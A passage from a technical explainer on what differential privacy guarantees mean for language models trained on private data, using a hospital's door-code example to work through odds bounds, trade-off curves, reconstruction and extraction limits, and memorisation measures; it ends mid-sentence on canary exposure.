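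It also covers fewer attackers than the corresponding result for pure differential privacy, because the failure probability is an average over datasets drawn from the attacker's own prior. The guarantee may not hold for an attacker whose prior is badly wrong, as Kasiviswanathan and Smith show with a counterexample from Dwork and McSherry. In a hospital version of the counterexample, the hospital publishes the number of messages that contain a door code, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. This satisfies the definition with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁸. The attacker is sure that nobody else's message contains a code and gives the patient's message a 50% chance of containing one. In fact 1,000 messages contain a code, so the published number is close to 1,000. That number is extremely unlikely under either of the attacker's hypotheses, but it is about 22,000 times more likely if the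 true count is 1 than if it is 0, so the attacker becomes almost certain that the patient's message contains a code. Under pure differential privacy with ε = 0.5, no output could have changed these odds by a factor of more than 1.65. The informed adversary avoids this mistake because they know the other records.

### A limit that can fail, with a known probability

Another repair keeps the odds bound, with a slightly larger factor, and limits how often it fails. Write $P$ for the distribution of trained models given the patient's true record and $Q$ for the distribution given some alternative. Choose an ε′ larger than ε, and let $B$ be the set of models that are more than $e^{\varepsilon'}$ times as probable under $P$ as under $Q$. Then $Q(B)$ is at most $e^{-\varepsilon'}P(B)$, and the privacy guarantee gives

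$$P(B) \le e^{\varepsilon}Q(B) + \delta \le e^{\varepsilon-\varepsilon'}P(B) + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(B) \le \frac{\delta}{1-e^{\varepsilon-\varepsilon'}}.$$

The odds can also move too far in the other direction. By the same argument, the models that are more than $e^{\varepsilon'}$ times as probable under $Q$ have at most this probability under $Q$. Under $P$ they have at most $e^{-\varepsilon'}$ times as much. Adding the two cases gives the total probability of failure:

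$$\delta' = \frac{\delta\,(1+e^{-\varepsilon'})}{1-e^{\varepsilon-\varepsilon'}}.$$

This proof comes from Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*. They credit an earlier proof to *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019).

For ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is close to VaultGemma's guarantee, setting ε′ = 3 gives δ′ = 10⁻¹⁰ × 1.05/0.632, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The odds between the patient's true code and another one change by a factor of at most $e^3$, about 20, except in roughly one training run in six billion. An attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion can reach at most 17%, compared with 6.9% if δ were 0. The same δ′ holds for the true code against all 999,999 others together, because averaging the guarantee over the alternatives leaves ε and δ unchanged.

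These figures assume a replace-one guarantee. Under an add/remove guarantee with the same numbers, a replacement counts as two steps, so the starting values are ε = 4 and δ = $(1+e^2)$ × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. (Several copies of a text increase δ in a similar way.)

Someone who starts from a tolerable failure probability can solve the formula for ε′ instead:

$$\varepsilon' = \log\frac{\delta' e^{\varepsilon} + \delta}{\delta' - \delta}.$$

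In the staff survey of Kazan and colleagues, with δ = 10⁻⁷ added to the guarantee of ε = 0.1, the manager's belief stays in the earlier range of 48% to 52% with a probability of at least 99%. At this 1% failure rate, ε′ is 0.10002, barely above ε. If the staff insisted on a failure rate of one in a million, ε′ would rise to 0.29 and the range would widen to between 43% and 57%.

A guarantee that the odds limit holds except with probability δ′, called probabilistic differential privacy, can fail after post-processing. This matters for attackers who see only the model's answers and never its weights. In an example from Kifer and colleagues, a procedure publishes two independent randomised responses about the same fact, each with ε = 1. Someone who reads both sees the odds for the truth rise by more than $e^{1/2}$ with probability 53%, because that requires both responses to be true. Someone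 who reads only the first sees such a rise with probability 73%. Discarding information can thus make a moderate change in the odds more frequent. The formula for δ′ avoids this problem because (ε, δ)-differential privacy survives post-processing, so it gives the same 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the model's answers.

### How often the limit fails in simulations

Sørensen and colleagues apply the conversion to an attacker trying to learn whether a certain person is in a dataset. The dataset has a fixed size, its members come from a known population, and the attacker knows all but one of the members. If the person is in the dataset, the attacker's posterior stays within the range for pure differential privacy, with ε′ in place of ε, except on a set of outputs where it may fall outside it. At a prior of 1% and ε′ = 3, this range runs from a twentieth of the prior to about 17 times the prior.

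To bound the failure probability, they take every other person who could be the missing member and collect the outputs for which the comparison with that person breaks the limit. For Gaussian noise they can compute the probability of this combined set exactly. If swapping one person for another shifts the true output by $r$ standard deviations of the noise, the comparison of those two people fails with probability

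$$\Phi(r/2 - \varepsilon'/r) + \Phi(-r/2 - \varepsilon'/r),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term covers odds that rise too far and the second covers odds that fall too far.

Sørensen and colleagues used simulations to measure how often the limits failed. In the main runs, the population had 100 people, each with a random number between 0 and 1, and the dataset held 90 of them. The mechanism published all 90 numbers with Gaussian noise. The researchers drew 1,000 such datasets, published each one a million times, and computed the attacker's posterior each time. For every privacy parameter from 0.2 to 2, the limits could in theory fail at most about 1.5% of the time, and the observed failures were about two orders of magnitude rarer.

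They conclude that real protection may be substantially stronger than the limit implies, which is probably right for an attacker with many candidates. But in another of their runs, the dataset held 99 of the 100 people, so only one alternative remained, and the observed failure rate matched the limit. The gap therefore comes from counting a failed comparison with any one candidate as an overall failure, even though the other candidates usually outweigh it in the average. There is no such averaging when an attacker has narrowed the door code down to two possibilities.

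The simulated δ was also never below 0.079, because observing much rarer failures would have taken too much computing time. A language model's δ is hundreds of millions of times smaller, and its training is far more complicated than adding noise to a list, so we should not assume that the factor of a hundred also holds for DP-SGD.

### The attacker as a tester

An older description of the guarantee needs no prior. An attacker decides whether the patient's message was in the training data. A false alarm is a "yes" about a model trained without the message, and a miss is a "no" about a model trained with it. If the false-alarm rate is α, differential privacy limits the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate, to $e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta$. At ε = 2, an attacker with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect the message at most 7.4% of the time, plus δ.

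The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best test is to answer "yes" whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold. A tester and a Bayesian therefore both use the likelihood ratio as their evidence from the model. The Bayesian multiplies it by the prior odds, while the tester compares it with a threshold chosen for an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Lowering the threshold catches more members and raises more false alarms. The trade-off curve $f$ gives the lowest possible miss rate $f(\alpha)$ at each false-alarm rate $\alpha$. If a procedure is perfectly private, no attacker can do better than random guessing, which misses a share $1-\alpha$ of members, so $f(\alpha) = 1-\alpha$. A lower curve means less privacy. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines a procedure as $f$-differentially private if no test between neighbouring datasets can achieve error rates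 below $f$.

An (ε, δ) guarantee corresponds exactly to the curve

$$f(\alpha) = \max\left\{1-(\alpha e^{\varepsilon}+\delta),\; \frac{1-\alpha-\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}},\; 0\right\}.$$

The first term is one minus the highest possible detection rate, and the second comes from exchanging the two datasets. This curve consists of straight lines. The curve for Gaussian noise is smooth:

$$f_{\mu}(\alpha) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\big).$$

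Here μ is the largest shift one record can cause, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Telling whether the message was in the data is then as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or μ. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3, which they call basically non-private, an attacker can keep false alarms and misses at 7% each.

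### What a single pair leaves out

A Gaussian mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for infinitely many pairs at once. For each ε, Dong and colleagues give the smallest valid δ:

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \Phi(\mu/2 - \varepsilon/\mu) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-\mu/2 - \varepsilon/\mu).$$

The full set of these pairs and the trade-off curve determine each other. Kifer and colleagues compare looking at one pair to "trying to understand an elephant by studying a single hair on its tail". A single pair gives only two straight lines that touch the curve from below.

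In the running example, a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 0.33 satisfies the definition with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, this pair alone limits the detection rate to 74%, while the full Gaussian curve limits it to 17%. The difference is even greater for the probability that the odds change by more than a given factor.

| Factor | Failure probability, knowing only ε = 2, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Failure probability for the Gaussian mechanism |
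|---|---|---|
| $e^{2}$ (7.4) | up to 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| $e^{2.1}$ (8.2) | up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| $e^{2.5}$ (12.2) | up to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| $e^{3}$ (20.1) | up to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The middle column can never fall below δ, because a procedure that publishes the record outright with probability δ may satisfy the same pair. The Gaussian mechanism never publishes the record outright, and larger changes in odds quickly become too rare to matter. The first row also confirms that δ is not the failure probability, since the Gaussian mechanism changes the odds by more than a factor of $e^2$ with a probability about twenty times δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

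DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise over thousands of steps, rather than once, and uses a random sample of records at each step. Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for privacy, which shows that the combined trade-off curve of many small private steps approaches a Gaussian one. But approximations based on this theorem can understate the privacy loss. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, therefore compute the actual curve numerically and then find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never rises above it.

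They did this for an image classifier trained with DP-SGD to ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Judging by that pair alone, an attacker with a 10% false-alarm rate might detect 99.95% of members. The full curve limits the attacker to 61%, and a Gaussian curve with μ = 1.57 matches it almost perfectly. As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues expect a good match when the noise multiplier σ is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. The Gaussian curve then overstates an attacker's greatest possible advantage (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) by at most two percentage points. They tested the rule for add/remove neighbours and training that samples each record independently at every step, so it may not hold for other ways of forming batches.

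Single (ε, δ) pairs are also hard to compare. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26, and one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.31, so the mechanism with the larger ε is more private. Because developers often choose δ according to dataset size, a ranking of language models by ε alone could easily be wrong. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers publish μ instead.

The full curve also improves estimates of what an attacker can infer about a person beyond whether their record was included. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) examines state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard calculation from this pair gives an upper bound of more than 99 percentage points on how much the release could raise an attacker's chance of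 guessing a personal attribute. Using the full curve lowers the bound to 52 points. The same method can also limit the chance of guessing a secret text.

An outsider can't reconstruct the curve from a published pair of ε and δ. Gomez and colleagues prove that for any ε and any δ above zero, some procedure satisfies the pair but has no finite μ, because it may publish a record outright. To rule out such a procedure, the hospital would have to publish μ, or the noise level, sampling rate and number of steps, from which others can compute the curve.

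## From odds about a record to the chance of guessing its text

An attacker who has narrowed the patient's code down to 493027 or 175530 has two hypotheses to compare. An attacker who knows only that the code has six digits has a million, and wants to name the right one. What matters then is the baseline κ, the best chance of guessing the secret without access to a model trained on it. If all codes are equally likely and the attacker gets one try, κ is one in a million. With a list budget m of three tries before the key safe locks, κ is three in a million. (Ordinary text has no such obvious κ, and estimating it is a separate problem.)

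### From two candidates to a million

Suppose that training satisfies pure ε-differential privacy for replace-one neighbours, and that the attacker knows every other record. The attacker studies the model θ and then submits a list Λ of at most m codes. Either the true code is on the list or it is not, so there are again two hypotheses. The prior probability of the first is π(Λ), the sum of the prior probabilities of the codes on the list. Any code on the list and any code off it belong to datasets that differ in one record, so θ is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. The posterior odds that the list contains the code are therefore at most

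$$e^{\varepsilon} \times \frac{\pi(\Lambda)}{1-\pi(\Lambda)}.$$

The attacker can draw up the list after months of work on the model, but no list of m codes has a prior probability above κ. Converting the odds to a probability gives

$$\Pr[\text{code on the list} \mid \theta] \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon}\kappa}{1+(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\kappa}.$$

This is the odds form of the bound. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*. Like the limit on the odds, the general version holds for every model that training could produce.

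At ε = 2, the attacker's chance of guessing the code rises from one in a million to at most 7.4 in a million, even if the model answers every prompt with the correct code, 493027. This is because a training procedure with this guarantee would have produced the same model at least 1/7.4 times as often if the message had contained any one of the 999,999 wrong codes instead. At ε = 8, the limit is 0.3%, but an attacker who starts with even odds on a patient's HIV status could become 99.97% confident. A guarantee that gives almost no protection to a yes-or-no fact can therefore still protect a long random secret.

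### The simpler bound and the choice of neighbours

The denominator in the odds form is never below 1, so the attacker's chance is also at most $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$. This simpler bound can also be proved without Bayes' rule. If the hospital trains without the patient's message, the attacker's list is independent of the code and contains it with probability at most κ. Adding the message multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This bound therefore holds for an add/remove ε, whereas the odds form would need ε to be doubled.

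The same comparison applies to the attacker's failures. If the message is left out of training, the attacker fails with probability at least 1 − κ, and including it can reduce this probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Under an add/remove guarantee, the chance of success is therefore at most the smaller of $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$ and $1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\kappa)$. For ε = 2, the bounds compare as follows.

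| Baseline κ | $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$ alone | Full add/remove bound | Odds form (replace-one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 7.4 in a million | 7.4 in a million | 7.4 in a million |
| 1% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 74% | 74% | 45% |
| 20% | above 100% | 89% | 65% |
| 50% | above 100% | 93% | 88% |

For a random code the choice of bound hardly matters, but for something the attacker could guess one time in ten it matters a lot. Someone who has only an add/remove ε might hope to do better by converting it to a replace-one guarantee of 2ε and then using the odds form. A little algebra shows that this never gives a lower figure than the add/remove bound. (The two are equal when κ is $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$.)

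### Reconstruction robustness

The bound $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$ comes from work on image classifiers. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, gave the attacker all training images but one, the training algorithm and the weights of the finished model. They trained many models, each with a different known image in place of the missing one, then trained a second network to predict that image from a model's weights. On ordinary classifiers, this recovered the missing image with high fidelity. Training with DP-SGD defeated the attack, even at values of ε far too large to stop the same attacker from determining whether a given image was in the data.

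They explain that a membership test needs only one bit of information, while a whole image contains a great many. They define an algorithm as (η, γ)-reconstruction robust, for a given prior, if no attack can come within an error η of the missing record with probability greater than γ, whatever the other records are. The tolerance η matters for images because a legible number plate is a privacy breach even if the reconstructed background is wrong. For the door code, only an exact match counts. The baseline κ is the prior probability that the best single guess falls within η of the truth.

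Balle and colleagues proved their bound for Rényi differential privacy, a variant that limits a weighted average of the likelihood ratio instead of its maximum. With order α and parameter ε, the probability of reconstruction is at most

$$\gamma = \left(\kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

As α goes to infinity, Rényi privacy becomes pure differential privacy and γ becomes $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$. They also showed that, under mild conditions on the prior, an ε that grows more slowly than a record's number of dimensions is enough to prevent reconstruction.

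They chose the informed adversary partly because a defence against it should also work against weaker attackers. For limits on the odds, that reasoning can fail when records are correlated, as in the example of the key safes with codes beginning with 49. Reconstruction robustness avoids this problem by fixing the other records first and then giving the attacker a prior over the missing one, so κ already includes whatever the other records reveal about the code.

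### Equal epsilon, unequal protection

For DP-SGD, the Rényi bound can be far too high. If every record takes part in each of T steps with noise multiplier σ, it becomes

$$\gamma = \exp\left(-\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\kappa)}-\sqrt{T/2\sigma^2}\right)^2\right)$$

as long as the first root is larger than the second. With ten equally likely candidates and √T/σ = 2, that is 99%. The exact trade-off curve for the same training gives 76%.

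Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, therefore worked directly with the distributions that DP-SGD produces. Their bound is the highest probability that a set of training outcomes can have with the target record included, given that the set has probability at most κ without it. They estimate it by simulating training noise without the record, keeping the fraction κ of samples with the highest likelihood ratios, and adding up those ratios.

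They also built an attack to test how close the bound was to what an attacker can achieve. The attacker sees the noisy gradient from every training step and has a shortlist of ten candidates. At each step, the attacker subtracts the gradients of the known records, which leaves the target's gradient plus noise. The attacker then computes the gradient each candidate would have contributed, measures how well it lines up with the remainder, adds the scores over all steps and picks the candidate with the highest total. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack's success rate came very close to the new bound at ε = 1, 10 and 100. The older Rényi bound was already vacuous at ε = 10.

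Hayes and colleagues then varied the share of the data used in each step, adjusting the noise to keep the guarantee fixed at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Share of data per step | Upper bound on reconstruction | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20% | about 15% |
| 99% | about 35% | about 32% |

Blind guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Both rows have the same published ε and δ, and those two values alone would allow a success rate of up to 98%. So two hospitals could report the same guarantee while one exposed its patients noticeably more than the other.

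These figures assume an attacker who can see the intermediate gradients, which are not normally released with a model. The sampling method is also too coarse for the door code, because with a million samples and κ at one in a million, the estimate would depend on a single sample. The exact curve does not have this problem.

### One formula for several attacks

Kulynych and colleagues prove that an informed adversary's success is at most

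$$1 - f(\kappa),$$

where f is the trade-off curve. The formula is the same for reconstructing a record, inferring one of its attributes and singling out a person by a description that fits nobody else in the data. Only κ changes. In the language of testing, κ takes the place of the false-alarm rate and the attacker's success takes the place of the detection rate.

The formula gives an upper bound of $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa+\delta$ for an (ε, δ) guarantee and $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa)+\mu)$ for a Gaussian curve. For example, for the Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26), the (ε, δ) pair alone limits the chance of guessing the six-digit code to 0.3%, while the full curve limits it to 0.024%, about twelve times lower.

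The limit of 52 percentage points for the 2020 US census comes from this formula, at whichever baseline makes the attacker's gain largest. The standard calculation from ε and δ gave more than 99 points, and the Rényi method of Balle and colleagues gives 73. With a symmetric curve, a gain of 52 points means a rise from 24% to 76%. The release and its noise are the same in all three calculations, so the two higher figures overstated the risk. (A developer with a fixed tolerance for risk could instead use the better calculation to add less noise.)

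Even $1-f(\kappa)$ is a loose bound for some secrets. When there are only two candidates, Kulynych and colleagues prove a tighter upper bound on the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, based on the smallest average error that the trade-off curve allows a tester with the attacker's prior. For a patient's HIV status at even odds, under a replace-one Gaussian guarantee with μ = 1.26, the general bound is 90% and the two-candidate bound is 74%.

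### Many secrets at once

So far the attacker has wanted one patient's code, but a regulator may worry about an attacker who tries to guess every patient's code. Swanberg and colleagues cover this case by drawing each person's secret from its own prior and counting how many the attacker gets right. The priors can differ but must be independent. Under pure differential privacy, the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given total than the number of heads from a set of independent biased coins, one per person. Each coin's probability of heads is the odds-form bound for that person's secret.

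Suppose that 499,286 patients, as many as there are message pairs in the Vanderbilt data, each have an independent random six-digit code, and that an attacker guesses each code once. Without a model, the attacker would expect 0.5 correct guesses and have a 39% chance of at least one. At ε = 2, a model trained on the codes could raise the expected number to 3.7 and the chance of at least one to 97.5%. Each patient is still well protected, but the hospital cannot promise that no code will be guessed. For a general trade-off curve, Swanberg and colleagues add a term equal to the number of targets times δ. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰ this term adds only 0.005 percentage points, but at δ = 10⁻⁵ it would make the bound useless.

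Secrets that people choose are less safe than random ones. Swanberg and colleagues modelled nine-digit passwords in which a few, such as 123456789, are very common. They measured an attacker's advantage as the gain over the baseline divided by the largest possible gain. At ε = 1, the bound on this advantage is 24% for the most popular password and far below 5% for the median one. At ε = 10, the bound is close to 100% for the most popular password but still negligible for a random nine-digit number.

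Some of that extra risk may come from looseness in the bound rather than from the passwords themselves. One test used an idealised mechanism that adds Gaussian noise directly to a coded version of the secret, with an attacker who makes the best possible use of the result. When all secrets were equally likely, the attacker's success matched the bound almost perfectly. For passwords and personal names it fell short, so the bound has some slack when a few candidates are much more likely than the rest. At ε = 10, a practical attack on a privately fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did much worse than the idealised attacker.

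### The extraction theorem

Che and colleagues define a game that covers the many ways an attacker can prompt a language model and decode its answers. The attacker knows the prefix and wants the secret suffix. They may send any number of prompts, choose each one based on earlier answers, see the model's full next-token probabilities and use any decoding rule. They then submit a list of at most m candidates and win if the secret is on it.

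The budget limits how many guesses the attacker can list, but not how many prompts they can send. With enough prompts, the attacker could learn everything the model computes, so the theorem treats them as if they held the model itself. The guarantee holds whatever they do with the model, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. One strategy is to draw completions at random, which succeeds if any of them matches. An attacker who draws a thousand completions has m = 1,000, which gives a baseline of one in a thousand for the door code and a limit of 0.74% at ε = 2.

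The theorem states that if training satisfies $f$-differential privacy for add/remove neighbours, every strategy wins with probability at most $1-f(\kappa)$. The proof follows the same outline as the one by Kulynych and colleagues.

Fix a secret $z$ and the other records. Let $h_z(\theta)$ be the probability that the attacker's list contains $z$ when the model is θ. The attack can serve as a membership test that answers "yes" whenever the list contains $z$. The test's false-alarm rate $\alpha_z$ is the average of $h_z$ over models trained without the record. Its detection rate is the average of $h_z$ over models trained with the record, which the privacy guarantee limits to at most $1-f(\alpha_z)$.

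Now average over all the secrets that the prior allows. A trade-off curve is convex, so $1-f$ is concave, and Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[1-f(\alpha_z)\big] \;\le\; 1-f\big(\mathbb{E}_z[\alpha_z]\big).$$

The average of $\alpha_z$ is the chance that a list produced using a model trained without the record contains the secret. Such a list is a guess, so this chance is at most κ. Since $1-f$ never decreases, replacing the average with κ completes the proof.

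Che and colleagues define the prior as the attacker's belief about the secret given everything the attacker knows apart from the model, including the rest of the training data. If a hundred other messages show that all the key-safe codes begin with 49, only 10,000 candidates remain, so the baseline is one in 10,000 and the limit at ε = 2 is 0.074%. The limit also applies to an attacker who has not read those messages and learns the pattern from the model, because knowing less cannot improve the attacker's best guess. When the baseline varies between possible training sets, the theorem uses its average.

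The result is an average over secrets and training runs, so an unlucky run could still expose the code if such runs are rare enough. Under pure differential privacy, the odds form is stronger in this respect because it limits the attacker's confidence after every run.

### How many bits a secret needs

A developer may want to know which secrets are safe at a given ε. Min-entropy answers this directly. If the likeliest candidate has probability $2^{-H}$, a list of m candidates has prior probability at most $m\,2^{-H}$. Under pure ε-differential privacy, the attacker's chance is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}m\,2^{-H}$. This is no greater than a tolerated risk τ if $H$ is at least

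$$H^* = \varepsilon \log_2 e + \log_2\frac{m}{\tau}.$$

For ε = 2, one guess and a tolerated risk of one in a thousand, the first term is 2.89 bits and the second is 9.97, so the secret needs about 12.9 bits. Four random digits are just enough, with 13.3 bits. Three digits have only 10.0 bits, so the chance of a correct guess could be as high as 0.74%. The patient's six digits have 19.9 bits, about 7 more than needed.

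Each additional unit of ε raises the required entropy by 1.44 bits, and each doubling of the list raises it by one bit. At ε = 8 the requirement is 21.5 bits, which the six-digit code no longer meets. The code also falls short at ε = 2 if the attacker may submit a thousand candidates, because the requirement is then 22.8 bits. If the guarantee includes a δ, τ − δ replaces τ in the formula, and the bound cannot fall below δ however high the entropy is.

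Meeting the threshold is enough to keep an attacker's chance of success at or below τ, whatever the prior. When the candidates are equally likely and τ is at most one half, the threshold is also necessary, since below it some algorithm with the same ε lets an attacker exceed τ. For larger τ, the formula can be too strict. At ε = 1 and τ = 0.9, it requires 1.595 bits for a single guess. Three equally likely candidates have only 1.585 bits, yet no attacker can name the right one more than 75% of the time.

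### What "tight" means here

Che and colleagues prove that the theorem cannot be improved in general by constructing a procedure that reaches the limit exactly. For a single guess at the door code with ε = 2, the procedure publishes a random code if the patient's message is missing from the data. If the message is present, it publishes the true code with probability 6.4 in a million and a random one otherwise. The published code is then correct 7.4 times in a million, which is $e^2$ times the baseline. A version that publishes m codes reaches the limit for longer lists of guesses.

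So no one can prove a tighter limit from the trade-off curve and κ alone, at least for equally likely secrets and add/remove neighbours. As with randomised response, DP-SGD may leak much less than this construction.

Che and colleagues leave the exact threshold for replace-one neighbours open. For pure differential privacy, the odds form settles it. Extend randomised response to N equally likely codes by making the true code $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to be published as any other. It comes out with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+N-1)$, which is the odds form with κ = 1/N, and a version that publishes several codes again covers longer lists. The highest safe baseline is therefore

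$$\kappa = \frac{\tau}{\tau+e^{\varepsilon}(1-\tau)}.$$

When the risk is small, this is almost the same as the add/remove value of $e^{-\varepsilon}\tau$, so the 12.9 bits in the example barely change.

For secrets that are not equally likely, the exact limit is still unknown, and min-entropy can be a crude guide. In one experiment, Che and colleagues planted a secret with a min-entropy of 2.5 bits, released noisy counts at ε = 1, and let an attacker submit four candidates. Based on min-entropy alone, the baseline is at most 71%, but the four most likely candidates had a combined probability of only 36%. The theorem then allowed a success rate of 76%, and the attacker achieved 41%. When the secret had ten bits and all candidates were equally likely, the attacker recovered it 1% of the time under the same mechanism.

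The theorem also helps explain why differential privacy does not by itself prevent extraction, as *Beyond Indistinguishability* proved. If an attacker can win the game of Che and colleagues with probability above τ against a differentially private procedure, the secret's baseline must already have been above the safe level. *Beyond Indistinguishability* measures extraction by the number of queries needed to make a model emit a text, whereas Che and colleagues count only the final candidates. But in any example that fits both definitions, the text must have been fairly easy to guess before training.

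## Which kinds of memorisation the bound covers

The extraction theorem limits the chance that an attacker can name a secret after studying the model. Researchers who measure memorisation seldom run that attack. Instead, they prompt a model with half of a training text, rank a planted text against similar ones, or retrain the model without a text and compare the results. Differential privacy limits each of these measures in a different way, and a text can score high on one and low on another.

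### Reproducing a text exactly or almost exactly

The prefix-and-suffix test can miss memorised text when it uses greedy decoding, a version called greedy discoverable extraction. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from the open model Pythia 12B. After a 50-token prefix, greedy decoding reproduces only the first 36 tokens of the suffix, whereas random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step yields the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

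They therefore define a text as (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent samples contain the suffix at least once with probability p or more. If a single sample succeeds with probability $q$, this requires $1-(1-q)^n \ge p$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}.$$

At $q$ = 0.162, 14 samples are enough for a 90% chance of success. The tester can compute $q$ without drawing any samples, because one pass through the text gives the probability of every token.

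Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 Enron training emails from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling with unlimited attempts extracted 9.04%. With few attempts, sampling extracts fewer emails than greedy decoding. If an email counts only when the chance of extracting it is at least one half, sampling needs more than 17 attempts to match the greedy rate. Hayes and colleagues also checked that many attempts do not simply produce texts by luck. With 500,000 attempts and a required chance of success of at least 0.9, 4.4% of the training emails counted as extractable, compared with 0.3% of emails from a collection the model had not seen.

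Near-verbatim extraction also accepts small deviations, usually up to some number of inserted, deleted or substituted characters. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation from Llama 1 13B matches the book except that it ends with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so it fails the exact test. Sampling produces the exact passage with probability 14.3%, the version with the ellipsis with 14.8%, and another close variant with 6.7%, for a total of 36%.

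Accepting looser matches also makes lucky guesses more common. If one wrong digit is acceptable, 55 codes match 493027, and the baseline rises from one in a million to 55 in a million.

For a fixed prefix and suffix, all these tests are computations on the trained model, so they count as post-processing under any decoder. Let $q_\theta$ be the probability that model θ emits the suffix. If $D$ contains the patient's message and $D'$ does not, then

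$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim A(D)}[q_\theta] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim A(D')}[q_\theta] + \delta.$$

The proof uses the fact that the average of $q_\theta$, which lies between 0 and 1, equals the integral of $\Pr[q_\theta > t]$ over $t$ from 0 to 1. For each $t$, the models with $q_\theta > t$ form a set to which the definition of differential privacy applies. Applying the definition to each set and integrating over $t$ gives the inequality, with δ appearing only once.

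*Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Stock, Shilov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a property of this kind. Its guarantees against reconstruction held in experiments on several language models, including a fine-tuned GPT-2.

Under greedy decoding, $q_\theta$ is either 0 or 1, and its average is the share of training runs that yield a leaking model. For n samples, $q_\theta$ becomes the probability of at least one match, and δ is not multiplied by n because all the samples come from the same model. For near matches, $q_\theta$ is the probability of producing any acceptable text, so at ε = 2 the door code's probability of 55 in a million can rise to at most 406 in a million.

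Unlike the extraction theorem, this inequality needs no prior over secrets. It compares the model with one trained without the message, and gives little protection if that other model would often emit the text anyway.

### An average over training runs

The inequality bounds an average over training runs, not the behaviour of the particular model that the hospital releases. Suppose that models trained without the patient's message emit some phrase from it 1% of the time on average. At ε = 2, leaving δ aside, training with the message can raise that average to 7.4%. The guarantee allows every run to yield a model that emits the phrase 7.4% of the time, but it also allows 7.4% of runs to yield a model that always emits it while the rest yield models that never do. In the second case, the hospital could release a model that always emits the phrase.

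A limit on the average also limits how many runs can have a high $q_\theta$. By Markov's inequality, the share of runs in which $q_\theta$ is at least $t$ cannot exceed the average divided by $t$. For a random door code at ε = 2, the average is at most 7.4 in a million, so at most about one run in 68,000 yields a model that emits the code half the time or more. Che and colleagues mention that this extra factor appears when their averages are turned into statements that hold with high probability.

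The hospital can also test its own model directly, since it knows the code and can compute the model's probability for those six digits. The result applies to the released model, but only for one prompt and one decoder. Che and colleagues prove that an extraction rate measured with a fixed prompt can rise when someone alters the model without using the protected data again, whereas the limit from differential privacy holds after any such change. If the hospital keeps retraining until the model passes the test, its choice of model depends on the patient's message, so the ε of a single run no longer describes the whole procedure.

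Under pure differential privacy, the bound on posterior odds holds for every run, but it limits only what an attacker can justifiably believe. If an unlucky run produces a model that always prints 493027, an attacker who tries that code will open the key safe, even if they had little reason to trust it.

### Canary exposure

A tester can also plant canaries, which are artificial texts, in the training data and see whether the model prefers them to similar texts that it never saw. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, explains how to read the resulting score. Suppose the hospital adds some invented messages with random door codes and keeps another 1,024 such messages out of training as references. It computes the model's loss on each message, which is lower the more probable the model finds the text. With $n$ references, a canary's exposure is

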